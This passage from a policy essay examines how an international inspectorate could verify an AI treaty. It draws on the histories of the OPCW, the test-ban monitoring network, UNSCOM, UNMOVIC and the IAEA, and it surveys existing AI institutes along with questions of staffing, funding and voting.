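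Gray also points out that an organisation with little to do can be worth keeping, because it preserves legal authority and institutional memory for when politics change. This happened in Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, spent years in dispute with Bashar al-Assad's government. Within months of his fall in December 2024, OPCW experts were back in the country visiting suspected sites.

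But waiting does more damage to an inspectorate than to a trade organisation. If inspectors return to Iran, they will have to reconstruct what happened to the uranium while nobody was measuring it. For AI, even a short gap in inspections could be long enough for a forbidden training run.

### A network without a treaty and inspectors without support

Two other organisations had almost opposite strengths. The states that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a preparatory commission in Vienna in November 1996 to build the treaty's monitoring system. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

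| | Test-ban organisation | UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Collects data from agreed stations, but can't inspect until the treaty is in force | Could inspect any site in Iraq without notice |
| Annual budget | About $130 million, shared among the states that signed | Roughly $25–30 million, from donations and Iraqi funds |
| Staff | About 300, on its own contracts | Many on loan from governments |
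| Result | Has operated for three decades | Left Iraq in December 1998 and closed a year later |

In seven years, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It had helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. But its authority came from the Security Council, whose members increasingly disagreed about whether to keep sanctions on Iraq. UNSCOM also relied on borrowed staff, which made it easier for the CIA to infiltrate. That infiltration gave Iraq a justified complaint and weakened support for the inspections in Moscow, Beijing and Paris. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

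The Security Council corrected some of this in UNMOVIC, the replacement it created in 1999. Its inspectors were UN employees, and its funding came from a fixed 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue under a UN programme. Iraq still did not let it in until November 2002, almost three years later. Four months after that, its inspectors left because the United States was about to invade. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of the banned weapons. Better staffing and funding made UNMOVIC more independent, but they could not stop a permanent member of the Council from going to war.

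The test-ban organisation requires much less from its members. A seismic station picks up signals from far beyond its host's borders and reveals little about the host's other secrets. The design drew on years of trials by the Group of Scientific Experts, so governments knew what they were paying for. By the mid-2020s, about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were ready. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although it was only partly built at the time of the first.

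The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives member states useful data every year, whether or not anybody tests a bomb. Tsunami warning centres use the data, and the network's stations tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima accident in 2011. These uses help a finance ministry justify its country's annual payment. When Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in November 2023, it said it would keep its stations running.

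The organisation has succeeded partly because its powers are limited. It practises on-site inspections, including a large exercise in Jordan in 2014, but has never carried out a real one. In 2001 the United States temporarily stopped funding these preparations but continued to fund the monitoring network. A similar AI body might keep collecting satellite images and chip records for decades without ever being allowed into a data centre.

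### Votes, vetoes and technical annexes

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) offers a check on these lessons by comparing five arrangements for technologies with civil and military uses. For each one, it examines the arrangement's powers, its rules for making decisions and a case of suspected cheating.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What happened under strain |
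|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A Board of 35 states, usually by majority | It reported Iran to the Security Council |
| START treaties | American and Russian officials, by consensus | Russia stopped inspections under New START |
| OPCW | A council of 41 states, usually by two-thirds | Its members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | All members, by consensus | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists |
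| Biological Weapons Convention | Conferences of its members, with no inspectors | It missed a Soviet programme employing more than 50,000 people |

Consensus rules let any single state block action in both the START commission and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wasil and colleagues note that members also could not expel Russia from Wassenaar, so other countries introduced export controls outside it. Majority voting let the IAEA and the OPCW reach findings, but remedies usually depended on the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

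The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but its longevity is little evidence that it works. Its support unit has three full-time staff, and no institution under it could have detected the Soviet programme, which became known through defectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong verification is essential. Their cases show that an enormous violation can go undetected without it. However, having strong verification does not ensure that it will continue, since Russia ended the detailed inspections under New START.

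When one OPCW member accuses another and requests a challenge inspection, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This is far stronger than the consensus rule in MIRI's draft. Yet by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no government had requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared making a false accusation, revealing their intelligence or being challenged in return.

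The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a faster way to change its technical annexes. If the council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change takes effect without another round of ratification. Otherwise, a conference of all members decides. After the nerve agent Novichok poisoned a former Russian spy in England in March 2018, the members agreed to add that family of chemicals to the list of controlled substances. The addition took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

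That was quick for a treaty with 193 members, but at the rate of improvement used earlier, AI training would become about twelve times as efficient in the same time.

### The AI institutions that already exist

Several public bodies study or test advanced AI. None has a mandate to verify an agreement between governments, although people sometimes describe these bodies as the beginnings of an international inspectorate.

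| Body | Main work | Resources | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 | Tests models, mainly by agreement with companies | About £66 million a year | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, founded in 2023 under another name | Voluntary standards and testing | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | None |
| European Union's AI Office, founded in 2024 | Enforces EU law on general-purpose models | More than 100 staff | Can require documents and access to models sold in the EU |
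| International network of AI institutes, launched in 2024 | Compares testing methods | Its members' own staff | None |
| UN scientific panel, established in 2025 | Summarizes research on non-military AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 | Cooperation on AI development and rules | No budget in the original proposal | None proposed |

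The EU's AI Office comes closest to an inspectorate, because it can fine companies that refuse to cooperate. But it enforces EU law and has no right to enter an American or Chinese data centre to check compliance with a treaty. The British institute has more experience of testing the newest models, but its access depends largely on companies' goodwill, and they could be less willing to cooperate if its findings might lead to sanctions against their own government.

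The international network began with nine countries and the EU, but not China, so it can't serve as a neutral meeting place for the two main rivals, China and the United States. The UN panel includes experts from both countries, but its job is to assess published evidence. The General Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

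These institutions are still in the early decades that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified as dangerous, and their purposes are still changing. The American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. A new government can change a national institute's priorities in a few weeks, which may be useful for research but would worry a foreign state that relied on the institute's measurements.

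### Staffing an AI inspectorate

An inspectorate that watched every large data centre would need many more inspectors than the IAEA has. Suppose there are 100 sites, each with two inspectors on duty at all times. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays, so the inspectorate would need about 1,000. If each cost $200,000 a year, including travel and support, the total would be about $200 million a year, enough to buy about 6,400 H100 chips at the 2025 price in MIRI's paper.

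Governments can therefore afford the cost, but they could still withhold the money during a dispute. The old European commission for the Danube depended less on governments because it charged passing ships and kept its own treasury. It also had its own police and courts. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks its authority and expertise helped it survive the First World War. An AI inspectorate could charge a fee on advanced chips, and a fee of 0.1% on $200 billion of sales would cover its whole cost. Legislatures would have to approve the fee, and the inspectorate would need reserves in case sales fell.

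Recruitment would be harder than funding, because the people who best understand large training runs work for the companies under inspection and earn far more than international civil servants. A 1946 American government report on nuclear energy, which Wasil and colleagues quote, warned that a job that involved only policing would attract the kind of men who had joined "prohibition squads". It recommended that the international body also do constructive research. An AI inspectorate could likewise develop safety tests and defences against cyberattacks, which would also be useful to its members when nobody was cheating.

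Companies could lend the inspectorate engineers, but UNSCOM shows the danger of borrowed staff. An engineer who expects to return to an American company might notice something valuable in a Chinese data centre, and Chinese officials would know of that risk. The inspectorate could instead hire people on its own contracts and bar them from working for a developer for a year after they left. That would protect secrets but make recruitment harder. The inspectorate would also have to keep retraining its staff. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years, which brings in new people but loses experience. An AI specialist who did nothing but inspect might be out of date well before seven years had passed.

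The equipment would age too. An AI treaty could leave room for new devices by stating what inspectors must establish and listing the sensors in an annex. The IAEA had similar room in 1995, when it adopted environmental sampling under agreements written more than twenty years earlier. But both governments would have to certify each new device, so either could delay replacing one that no longer worked. A fallback would make delay less tempting. For example, each sensor's certificate might expire after 12 months, and if the two governments had not agreed on a replacement by then, inspectors would visit the site every week until they did.

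Voting is a deeper problem, because two members can't form a majority when they disagree. The two countries could borrow the OPCW's rule and let an inspection proceed unless both voted to stop it. They could also admit other countries to bring in more money and break ties. Organisations with more members do survive longer, although successful ones also attract members. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that the departure of a dominant regional power can even prompt reform. An AI agreement probably wouldn't benefit like this if China or the United States left, because each would have joined mainly to restrain the other.

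The IAEA's long survival is also less encouraging for an AI inspectorate than it seems. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept its inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, so for nearly seventy years the strongest members have supported an agency that mainly inspects other countries. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect its two strongest members, and such inspections can end easily, as they did under New START.

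Negotiators could at least try to preserve the evidence during a suspension by keeping sealed recorders running in each data centre, so that returning inspectors could check the months they had missed. Iran accepted a version of this in February 2021, when the IAEA's cameras continued to film but Iran kept the recordings. Iran had many of the cameras removed in June 2022, and the IAEA never received the footage. Under an AI agreement, the recorders would need to send at least the hashes of each day's records out of the country as they were made. If the host then switched the recorders off, the other side would know the same day.
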